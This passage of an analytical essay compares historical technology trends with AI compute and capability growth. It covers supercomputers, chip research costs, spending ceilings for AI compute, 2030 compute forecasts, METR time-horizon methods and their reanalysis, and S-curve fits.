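His formula also shows a weakness in how we split a trend into spending and efficiency. If length, energy and power all rise a hundredfold, the cost rises only tenfold, so each dollar buys ten times as much energy without any new invention. Some apparent efficiency gains can therefore come from building bigger machines, and those gains end when budgets stop growing.

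### Supercomputers after 2008

Spending and efficiency are easier to separate in supercomputers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) tracked the world's 500 fastest machines and found that performance growth slowed in 2008. To find out why, the paper separated the number of processors in new machines from the performance of each processor, leaving out machines with specialised chips such as GPUs.

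| Yearly growth factor | Up to 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per new machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Performance per processor | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| The two multiplied together | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Measured growth in performance | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Processors kept improving at the same rate, but buyers added them more slowly. The number of processors is only a proxy for spending, since the price of a processor can change. Even so, this is close to what the invented example predicts, with growth falling back towards the rate that efficiency alone can sustain. Over 11 years, the slowdown reduces a thousandfold gain to a hundredfold one. Growth has not returned to the old curve, and according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), returning to it would take an enormous investment.

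### Efficiency costs money too

Solar modules and computer chips improved steadily for four decades or more, and both trends seem to have been driven by efficiency. But improving efficiency also takes resources. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of it concerned semiconductors. They divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Other ways of counting the industry's research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

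Omitting research from the early years could make the increase look too large. Bloom and colleagues included companies that have since declined, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Counting Intel alone would have given a 347-fold increase.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found the same pattern in farming. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but corn yields did not grow any faster. Cotton is a partial exception. When research on crop protection is included, total research effort rose only 1.7-fold, and each researcher achieved slightly more.

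We are not convinced by Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the trend doesn't depend on effort. They base it on the fact that some technologies improved exponentially without exponential growth in patenting, but patents are a poor measure of effort over long periods. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patents per dollar of research spending have declined, so a field with a steady number of patents could have had a fast-growing research budget.

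The chip trend may have needed rising budgets, but only slowly rising ones. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year. If chip research kept growing at that pace and the workforce grew 1% a year, the share of workers who do chip research would take about 80 years to rise a hundredfold. In the invented example, a hundredfold increase took 4.3 years.

An efficiency trend might also fade gradually when its budget stops growing. Suppose research gets harder only as the technology advances, not as time passes. If the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, the rate of improvement t years later would have been the old rate divided by (1 + 0.067t), where 0.067 is the yearly growth in the logarithm of research effort. The rate would have taken about 15 years to halve, a gradual slowdown much like the one under Wright's law when production stalls.

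However, the data don't show what would have happened if the number of researchers had stayed constant. Chip companies may have hired more researchers partly because sales were growing, and some of the extra research may have achieved little.

### The rising cost of chip factories

Chip makers also need increasingly expensive factories. A leading-edge factory cost $3 billion to $5 billion in 2010, according to MIT Technology Review's *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010). *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, estimates that building enough capacity to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the 5-nanometre generation of chips and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for the 2-nanometre generation. The cost rose partly because new transistor designs make much of the existing equipment obsolete, whereas factories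 could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition.

An expensive factory can still make cheap transistors if it makes enough of them. The Chip History Center's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argues that the cost per transistor fell for this reason even as factories became more expensive. Creative Strategies thinks that chip makers can no longer count on this for the most advanced AI chips. *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* (Rupp and Selberherr, 2010) warned that economics might slow the growth in transistor counts some years before physics did.

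### When improvement pays for itself

Chip companies could afford all this because better chips brought in more money. When a price falls by 1%, revenue rises only if customers buy over 1% more. We can check whether they did with the production data behind Wright's law, if we assume that annual production grew as fast as cumulative production.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly growth in log production | Growth in total sales |
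|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 9% a year |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 21% a year |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 22% a year |

Transistor sales grew slightly faster than the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured, so the industry could have paid for 18 times as many researchers without spending a larger share of its revenue on them. This growth in research did not depend on a government tripling its budget every decade.

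The unit costs of solar modules and particle accelerators fell at similar rates. The main difference we see is that solar companies sold modules to a growing number of customers, while colliders produced scientific knowledge, which brought in no revenue to pay for the next collider.

Spending funded by revenue still has a limit, set by what customers will pay rather than what a sponsor will give. If an industry with sales of 0.01% of the economy grows 22% a year while the economy grows 2%, its sales reach 1% of the economy in about 26 years. The growth could end earlier if customers have all they want, or if investors spend in anticipation of revenue that never comes.

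A technology could also raise the limit on spending by making the whole economy grow faster. Computer chips contributed to economic growth, but nowhere near enough to support spending that triples every year.

### Cases rather than statistics

We don't know of any study that has measured how much spending contributed to growth across a large set of trends and then compared how long the trends lasted. We chose Apollo, accelerators and supercomputers because their growth ended or slowed, while solar modules and chips are famous for how long their growth has lasted, so comparing the two groups is bound to make spending-driven trends look shorter.

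AI Impacts' eleven series of trends that stopped allow a very crude check. Two of them, the fuel efficiency of farm tractors and the efficiency of steam power plants, measure physical efficiency. They contain four periods of progress, which lasted 12.5 years on average. Two others, the height of structures and the length of bridge spans, measure things that a larger budget can directly increase. Their four periods of progress lasted about 25 years on average.

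This is the opposite of what we would expect if spending-driven trends ended sooner, but it is very weak evidence. Physics limits how efficient an engine can be, whereas the cost of a product can keep falling for other reasons. The series also don't include how much people spent on each bridge or tower, and some of the gains in size probably came from better steel and design.

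## What do the base rates imply for AI compute?

AI chips will probably keep giving more computing power per dollar for years, as earlier chips did. Spending on them can keep growing at its present rate for only about two to five more years, unless AI transforms the economy. Bigger budgets account for over half of the growth in AI computing power, or compute, and more than three quarters of the growth in compute for the largest training runs. We therefore expect growth in compute to slow markedly rather than stop.

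### How fast compute is growing

The table shows the growth rates that Epoch AI published in November 2026.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

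In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its current estimate is fivefold, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, but recent data are sparse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little information is available on the leading companies' unreleased designs after early 2025. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs should now take nearly ten times as many, but outsiders can't check this.

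Chip sales are easier to track, because chip makers publish their revenue. Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The sixfold growth of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. The database covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers from 2024 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). Adding designers partway through makes early growth in the total look faster than it was.

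The capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To produce each word, a chip has to read much of the model, and a record of the task so far, from its memory. Large models also run on many chips, which have to exchange data. A chip can therefore spend much of its time waiting for data, however fast its arithmetic. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which have improved more than arithmetic in recent chips.

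The choice of measure greatly affects the forecast. Over four years, growth of 4.6-fold a year multiplies capacity by about 450, while growth of 2.6-fold a year multiplies it by about 46. The higher figure covers only one year, so we use the 8-bit figures below, which cover more years.

### Bigger budgets and better chips

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in spending gives the part that comes from efficiency.

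| Series | Total growth per year | Growth in spending | Growth in efficiency | Spending's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.43-fold | 78% |
| All compute available to OpenAI | 4.1-fold | 3-fold | 1.35-fold | 78% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.33-fold | 69% |
| AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.68-fold | 1.49-fold | 57% |

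The figures for OpenAI's compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and those for its spending from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The supercomputer figures come from a newsletter in which Epoch AI reported that performance doubled every nine months and purchase costs every 13 months. The periods covered differ a little, so the shares are approximate.

We can check the last row against company accounts. Epoch AI found that capital spending by five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, has grown about 70% a year since 2023. This nearly matches the 1.68-fold growth we get by division, although the spending also covers buildings and other equipment.

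The historical databases cover only efficiency. A 49% yearly rise in performance per dollar means that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 33% a year, a drift of −0.40. That cost falls much faster than the cost of solar modules but slower than the cost of transistors, so this part of the trend is within historical experience.

Earlier trends stopped or broke at estimated rates of 1.4% to 6.7% a year, not counting short flat spells. At those rates, the efficiency trend has a 76% to 95% chance of lasting another four years without a break. A break could also be a speed-up.

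The 49% figure is less certain than this calculation suggests. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Intel's chip density rose in similar waves, but the AI chip series covers too few waves to establish its long-run average growth rate.

### How long can spending keep growing?

Revenue, capital or electric power could limit spending. Nobody knows how high these limits are, so the table uses a low and a high value for each to calculate the time until spending reaches it. We assume a world economy of $120 trillion that grows 3% a year.

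| Limit | Level in 2026 | Growth per year | Years to low ceiling | Years to high ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion a year | 3-fold | 2.9 (2% of the world economy) | 4.4 (10% of the world economy) |
| AI capital spending | $1 trillion a year | 1.7-fold | 1.7 (2% of the world economy) | 5.0 (10% of the world economy) |
| Power for AI | 30 gigawatts | 1.7-fold | 3.1 (156 gigawatts) | 4.6 (350 gigawatts) |

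The high ceilings are very generous, because capital spending of 10% of the world economy would be more than a third of all current world investment, including housing and roads.

Revenue doesn't seem to be the main constraint on AI compute yet. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Spending on compute has grown more slowly, about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. But You and Bye calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will have reshaped the economy.

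Capital is already tighter. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while spending on the Apollo program peaked at about 0.4%. The hyperscalers' capital spending has grown 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown 23%. On those trends, capital spending overtakes operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle had already reached that point and Microsoft would not until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, The Next Web (2026) reported in July.

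If these companies could spend only what their operations bring in, growth in their capital spending would have to slow to 23% a year. If chips kept improving at the current rate, the computing power they buy would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

So far, they and the AI developers have been able to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a project to supply Anthropic with data centres and chips. Anthropic announced the project when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. The chip maker Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 8.5% for a portion without the guarantee and 5.75% for most of the rest, a difference partly explained by the guaranteed lenders also being repaid first. This is good evidence that financing won't stop growth immediately. It also means spending depends on investors'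 expectations of future revenue, so it could fall quickly if those expectations change.

The power estimates are the roughest. AI computing uses tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, and we start from 30. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so $1 trillion a year would pay for 26 more gigawatts each year. The low ceiling is the consultancy McKinsey's projection of data centre demand for 2030, as cited by The Information, rather than a physical limit. The high ceiling is about a tenth of the world's current electricity generation. Local limits could matter sooner, because power plants and grid connections take years to build.

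The companies that train the largest models can increase their compute faster than the world's total for a while, by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that they can't outgrow the industry, and fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year.

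Taking the limits together, we expect growth in spending to slow sharply between about 2028 and 2031. Faster economic growth could postpone this. For example, if AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 20% a year, capital spending would take about seven years instead of five to reach 10% of the economy.

Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, better chips would still multiply the computing power sold by about 1.5 a year, doubling it every 19 months. That is close to the pace before deep learning, when training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, according to *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* (2022).

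Growth in the stock of installed chips would slow more gradually. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. If spending then stopped growing but chips kept improving, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second.

### Earlier predictions of the end

In 2018, OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. It noted that the world was spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, which left plenty of room for larger runs.

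In July 2018, Carey concluded in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that budgets could support such growth for at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically. Even starting from $10 million, the cost of a training run would reach $20 trillion within six years if compute grew 11.5-fold a year and got no cheaper.

The trend ended much sooner than Carey's limit. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also found a slowdown around 2018, after which the compute of the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows 23,000-fold in seven years, compared with 27 million-fold under the old trend.

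Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident in this explanation. The later growth rate also depends on whether the estimate includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, and that unusually high last point accounts for part of its faster growth rate.

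Carey's upper limit was a poor guide to when the trend would end, though it wasn't wrong. A spending ceiling gives the date by which growth must slow, but something else can slow it earlier. The same is true of the ceilings in our table.

Lohn and Musser returned to the question in 2022 in *AI and Compute*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used OpenAI's rate, although growth had already slowed, and found that cheaper computing would sustain that rate for only a few more months. Their reasoning was sound. If the price of computing halves every four years, a trend that needs 11.5-fold growth a year reaches a given budget only about 8% later than it would at constant prices.

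They also warned that there might not be enough chips, since excess demand had driven some GPUs to two or three times their retail price. But manufacturers expanded production, and by the end of 2025 they had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Shortages haven't disappeared, though, and GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

So the predictions that the 2018 trend was unsustainable were right about the rate, but compute kept growing fast for years at a lower one. A reader who concluded from them that compute scaling was nearly over would have been badly wrong.

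Financial analysts now expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly flat until 2030. The analysts may be right, but their recent record is poor. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Energy agencies similarly underestimated the growth of solar power.

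Extrapolation did better over a very short period. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Assuming no change from the previous quarter would have given $140.6 billion. But one quarter is much easier to forecast than four years.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, has a forecast closer to ours. It estimates that the compute of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year, while performance per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year. Growing budgets have to make up the difference, so compute growth would slow once budgets stop growing.

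The history of the trend provides another rough estimate. If the 2018 slowdown was the only break in the growth of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2026, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 36% chance of another break within four years. We think the true chance is higher, because the formula doesn't account for the spending ceilings.

### A forecast for 2030

We can show how uncertain extrapolation is by applying Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula to the computing power of the AI chips sold each year. Epoch AI's growth rates give one yearly increase of sixfold and three of 2.5-fold. These average 3.1-fold a year, with a volatility of 0.44 on the logarithmic scale. The median forecast is therefore a 94-fold increase over the next four years, the same as over the past four.

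With four past changes and a four-year horizon, the bracketed term in the formula is 4 + 16/4, or 8. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.44 × √8, or 1.24, which is a factor of 3.4. The table uses Student's t distribution because the record is so short. It shows how much narrower the range would be if a longer record had the same growth and volatility.

| Past yearly changes | Range with about a 68% chance | Range with about a 95% chance |
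|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21-fold to 410-fold | 1.8-fold to 4,800-fold |
| 10 | 31-fold to 280-fold | 9-fold to 980-fold |
| 33 | 37-fold to 240-fold | 14-fold to 620-fold |

Even the range in the first row is probably too narrow. It assumes independent shocks, and Epoch AI's single rate for the years since 2024 leaves out any fluctuations between those years. Correcting for autocorrelation, as Farmer and Lafond did for other technologies, widens the 68% range to between 15-fold and 600-fold.

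Very short records can produce absurdly wide ranges. OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The two annual growth rates are similar, so the estimated volatility is small, at 0.11. But two growth rates are too few to estimate volatility reliably, so the 95% range for growth over the next four years runs from 1.8-fold to about 41,000-fold.

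We should include the sixfold growth of 2023 in the calculation if it was a random shock, but drop it if it was part of an earlier trend that has ended. Dropping it lowers the median forecast from 94-fold to 39-fold. It also leaves only three changes, all identical, so we could not estimate the volatility from them.

Such a break can easily be mistaken for ordinary forecast error. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, for example, sales of Nvidia's AI chips rose from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Extrapolating from that period would have predicted a ninefold rise over the next two years, with a 68% range of 3-fold to 25-fold. If Nvidia has grown as fast as the industry since then, the actual rise was about sixfold, which is well within that range even though growth slowed sharply after 2023.

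An estimate of volatility from other technologies would help. Farmer and Lafond made one and found that faster trends fluctuate more. Their fitted line would give chip sales a volatility of 0.88, twice our estimate, and raise the typical four-year error from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 12. For training compute, the line would give a volatility of 1.24, so growth in an ordinary year could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 17-fold.

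We don't think it is safe to extend the line this far. Few of the technologies it is based on improved quickly, while chip sales have grown by 1.14 a year on the logarithmic scale and training compute by 1.61. The line also describes unit costs, whereas growth in chip sales depends heavily on how much companies spend. The AI data can't show which estimate is right either, because with only four changes, the 95% range for the volatility of chip sales runs from 0.25 to 1.6, which includes both our estimate and the line's.

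The spending ceilings narrow the forecast more, especially at the upper end. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, each dollar will buy 4.9 times as much computing power in four years. A 4,800-fold increase would then require about $970 trillion a year in capital spending, eight times the size of today's world economy. Even the median forecast of 94-fold would require $19 trillion a year.

| AI capital spending in 2030 | Computing power sold, compared with 2026 |
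|---|---|
| $1 trillion, no growth | 5-fold |
| $8 trillion, so that compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 39-fold |
| $13.5 trillion, 10% of the world economy | 67-fold |

These figures assume that chips keep the same share of capital spending. We expect growth between 5-fold and 39-fold, since the middle row already requires about 6% of the world economy. Growth could fall below that range if budgets shrink or chip improvement stalls for a long time, and could exceed it if AI causes an economic boom.

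## Do AI capability measures behave like technology performance curves?

Some measures of AI capability have grown exponentially, as the performance of many older technologies did. But the AI records cover several years rather than decades, the tests behind them keep changing, and some of the scales have a limit. So far, nearly all the changes in growth rate that researchers have found in the AI records are accelerations.

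### Why percentage scores flatten

Unit costs are easy to track for decades for four reasons. The unit, such as a kilogram of aluminium, stays roughly the same. The scale has no end, because a cost can keep halving without reaching zero. The method of measurement is stable, because every sale produces a price. And many producers kept records long before anyone wanted to study them.

Most AI tests, called benchmarks, are sets of questions, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. The unit is clear, but the scale ends at 100%. Suppose each new model has twice the previous model's odds of answering a typical question correctly. If the first gets 50%, the next five get 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The models improve at the same pace, but the gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 3. So an S-curve in a percentage score is not evidence that progress is slowing.

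New benchmarks now reach this limit very quickly. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Later models can raise these scores by at most two percentage points, even if they are much more capable.

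A composite index avoids the limit by linking easy tests to hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of Ho and colleagues' work, uses a method from educational testing called item-response theory. In the version that Epoch AI used for a similar index of mathematical ability, the formula is:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

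Suppose that a is 1 and that model A gets 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one. Under the formula, the new test is 4.4 units harder. If model B gets 50% on the new test, its ability is 2.2 units above A's. It would score about 99% on the old test, which could barely distinguish it from other strong models. Researchers can keep adding harder tests in this way, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new ones.

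The ECI's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but the index has no natural zero, so GPT-5 isn't "15% better". We can therefore ask only whether the index gains the same number of points each year, not whether it grows by a constant percentage. A constant yearly gain is still a reasonable counterpart to an exponential trend, because each point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor.

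### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more meaningful unit, the time skilled people need for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a script, and one of the longer ones, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

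They timed professionals on most of the tasks, over more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they relied on their own estimates. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time people take to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

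For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2, succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR calculates the horizon from whether the AI succeeds at each task, not from how long the AI works. A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a task in three minutes.

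Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. They used 12 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 (2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

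METR's trend line fits very well, with an r² of 0.98 as quoted in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). But as with the MIT collection, a high r² is weak evidence of a constant rate, and twelve points are too few to rule out a change in the rate.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of how long they are. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would hardly change. The length of a horizon also depends on which people METR times. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times could be 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers'.

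The scoring is also more lenient than in real work. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but were improving on them at a similar rate.

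### From seven months to three and a half

The 2025 paper already contained signs of faster growth. The o3 model was clearly above the long-run trend line, and the doubling time was 143 days when estimated only from models released in 2024. That estimate was based on few models, so METR kept a doubling time of seven months as its main figure.

METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher.

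At that pace, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would grow to 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable estimates, in six months. METR added the chart's last point, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026. The series is censored because it stopped when the tasks ran out, so we can't infer anything about AI progress from its end.

### What the 2026 reanalysis changes

METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with every doubling of the time it takes people. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that it fails for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

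The reanalysis proposes two new statistical models. Model 1 replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that is the same for every AI. Model 2 also estimates each task's difficulty separately, allowing for related tasks to be similarly hard, and accounts for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running an AI eight times on a task therefore adds much less information than eight independent attempts would.

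To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each one on four fifths of the task families and used it to predict the results on the rest. Both new models beat the old method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The biggest corrections were to the estimates for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The exponential trend still holds. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge it, and neither the old method nor the new ones use release dates to estimate horizons. Model 2 also gives each AI an ability score that isn't based on human time. When rescaled, these scores are almost identical to METR's original horizons, and they are closer to them than Model 2's own horizons are. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks, but with a misleading label in minutes.

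Because of that distinction, growth in the horizon can speed up or slow down while ability rises steadily. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit every year. Each unit normally triples its horizon, but in the flat region it multiplies the horizon by 15. The horizon then goes from 40 seconds to 2 minutes in the first year, to 30 minutes in the second and to 90 minutes in the third.

Leading models crossed the real flat region between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and April 2025, when o3 was released. That period overlaps with the reported acceleration, so the time horizon alone is weak evidence of how large the acceleration was. The same problem could return if METR adds longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty rises as much from 30-hour to 300-hour tasks as it does from 3-hour to 30-hour tasks.

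The method may not work at all outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time humans take to do a task was a poor predictor of AI success, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### An S-curve that failed quickly

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR considered state of the art and fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid:

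horizon = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point and then slows. METR had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

They also offered a theory. In their second model, the horizon depends on base ability, which comes from training on huge amounts of text, multiplied by reasoning ability, which comes from later training in working through problems. Each follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time and then flatten after the last one. On this view, AI resembles the airspeed record, which rose only as long as engineers kept inventing new engines.

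Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because they measured errors in time rather than in the logarithm of time. A 10% error on o3's 110 minutes counts about 750 times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4's 4 minutes. The few newest models therefore almost completely determine the S-curve, whereas METR's method gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different kinds of error and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

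We can estimate their ceiling from the inflection point, where an S-curve is at half its final height. At that point, around June 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 110 minutes, so the ceiling was probably a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in their data, had passed it before the paper came out. By May 2026, METR was warning about the reliability of horizons more than four times as long as the estimated ceiling.

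*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* plots Ge and colleagues' forecast against the next AI model released and ranks it first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the energy outlooks on solar power and the United Nations' projections of birth rates. This is slightly unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast. Their two-part model also allowed fast growth until mid-2026, so one strong release couldn't refute it.

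The failure has a simple mathematical cause. If E is the value of an exponential and γ is the ceiling, the matching S-curve is:

S = E/(1 + E/γ)

The two curves are almost equal while E is much smaller than γ. The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that start out the same.

| Exponential | S-curve with a 10-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 minutes | 59 minutes |
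| 4 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 hours | 6.2 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 64 hours | 8.6 hours | 39 hours |

When the exponential reaches one hour, the S-curves differ by less than 10%, though one ceiling is ten times the other. Any single model's horizon is uncertain by much more than that. Forecasters can't estimate the ceiling well from the data until growth has visibly slowed, and even then they can mistake a few weak releases in a row for a slowdown. Wagenvoort found that standard methods place ceilings too low, which suggests that this mistake is common.

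### One acceleration or two?

The best evidence that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 is that several measures show an acceleration. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, using only the data up to a given date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The ECI, METR's time horizon and the index of mathematical ability all showed a clear acceleration.

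Two straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate of improvement is uncertain.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for such conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

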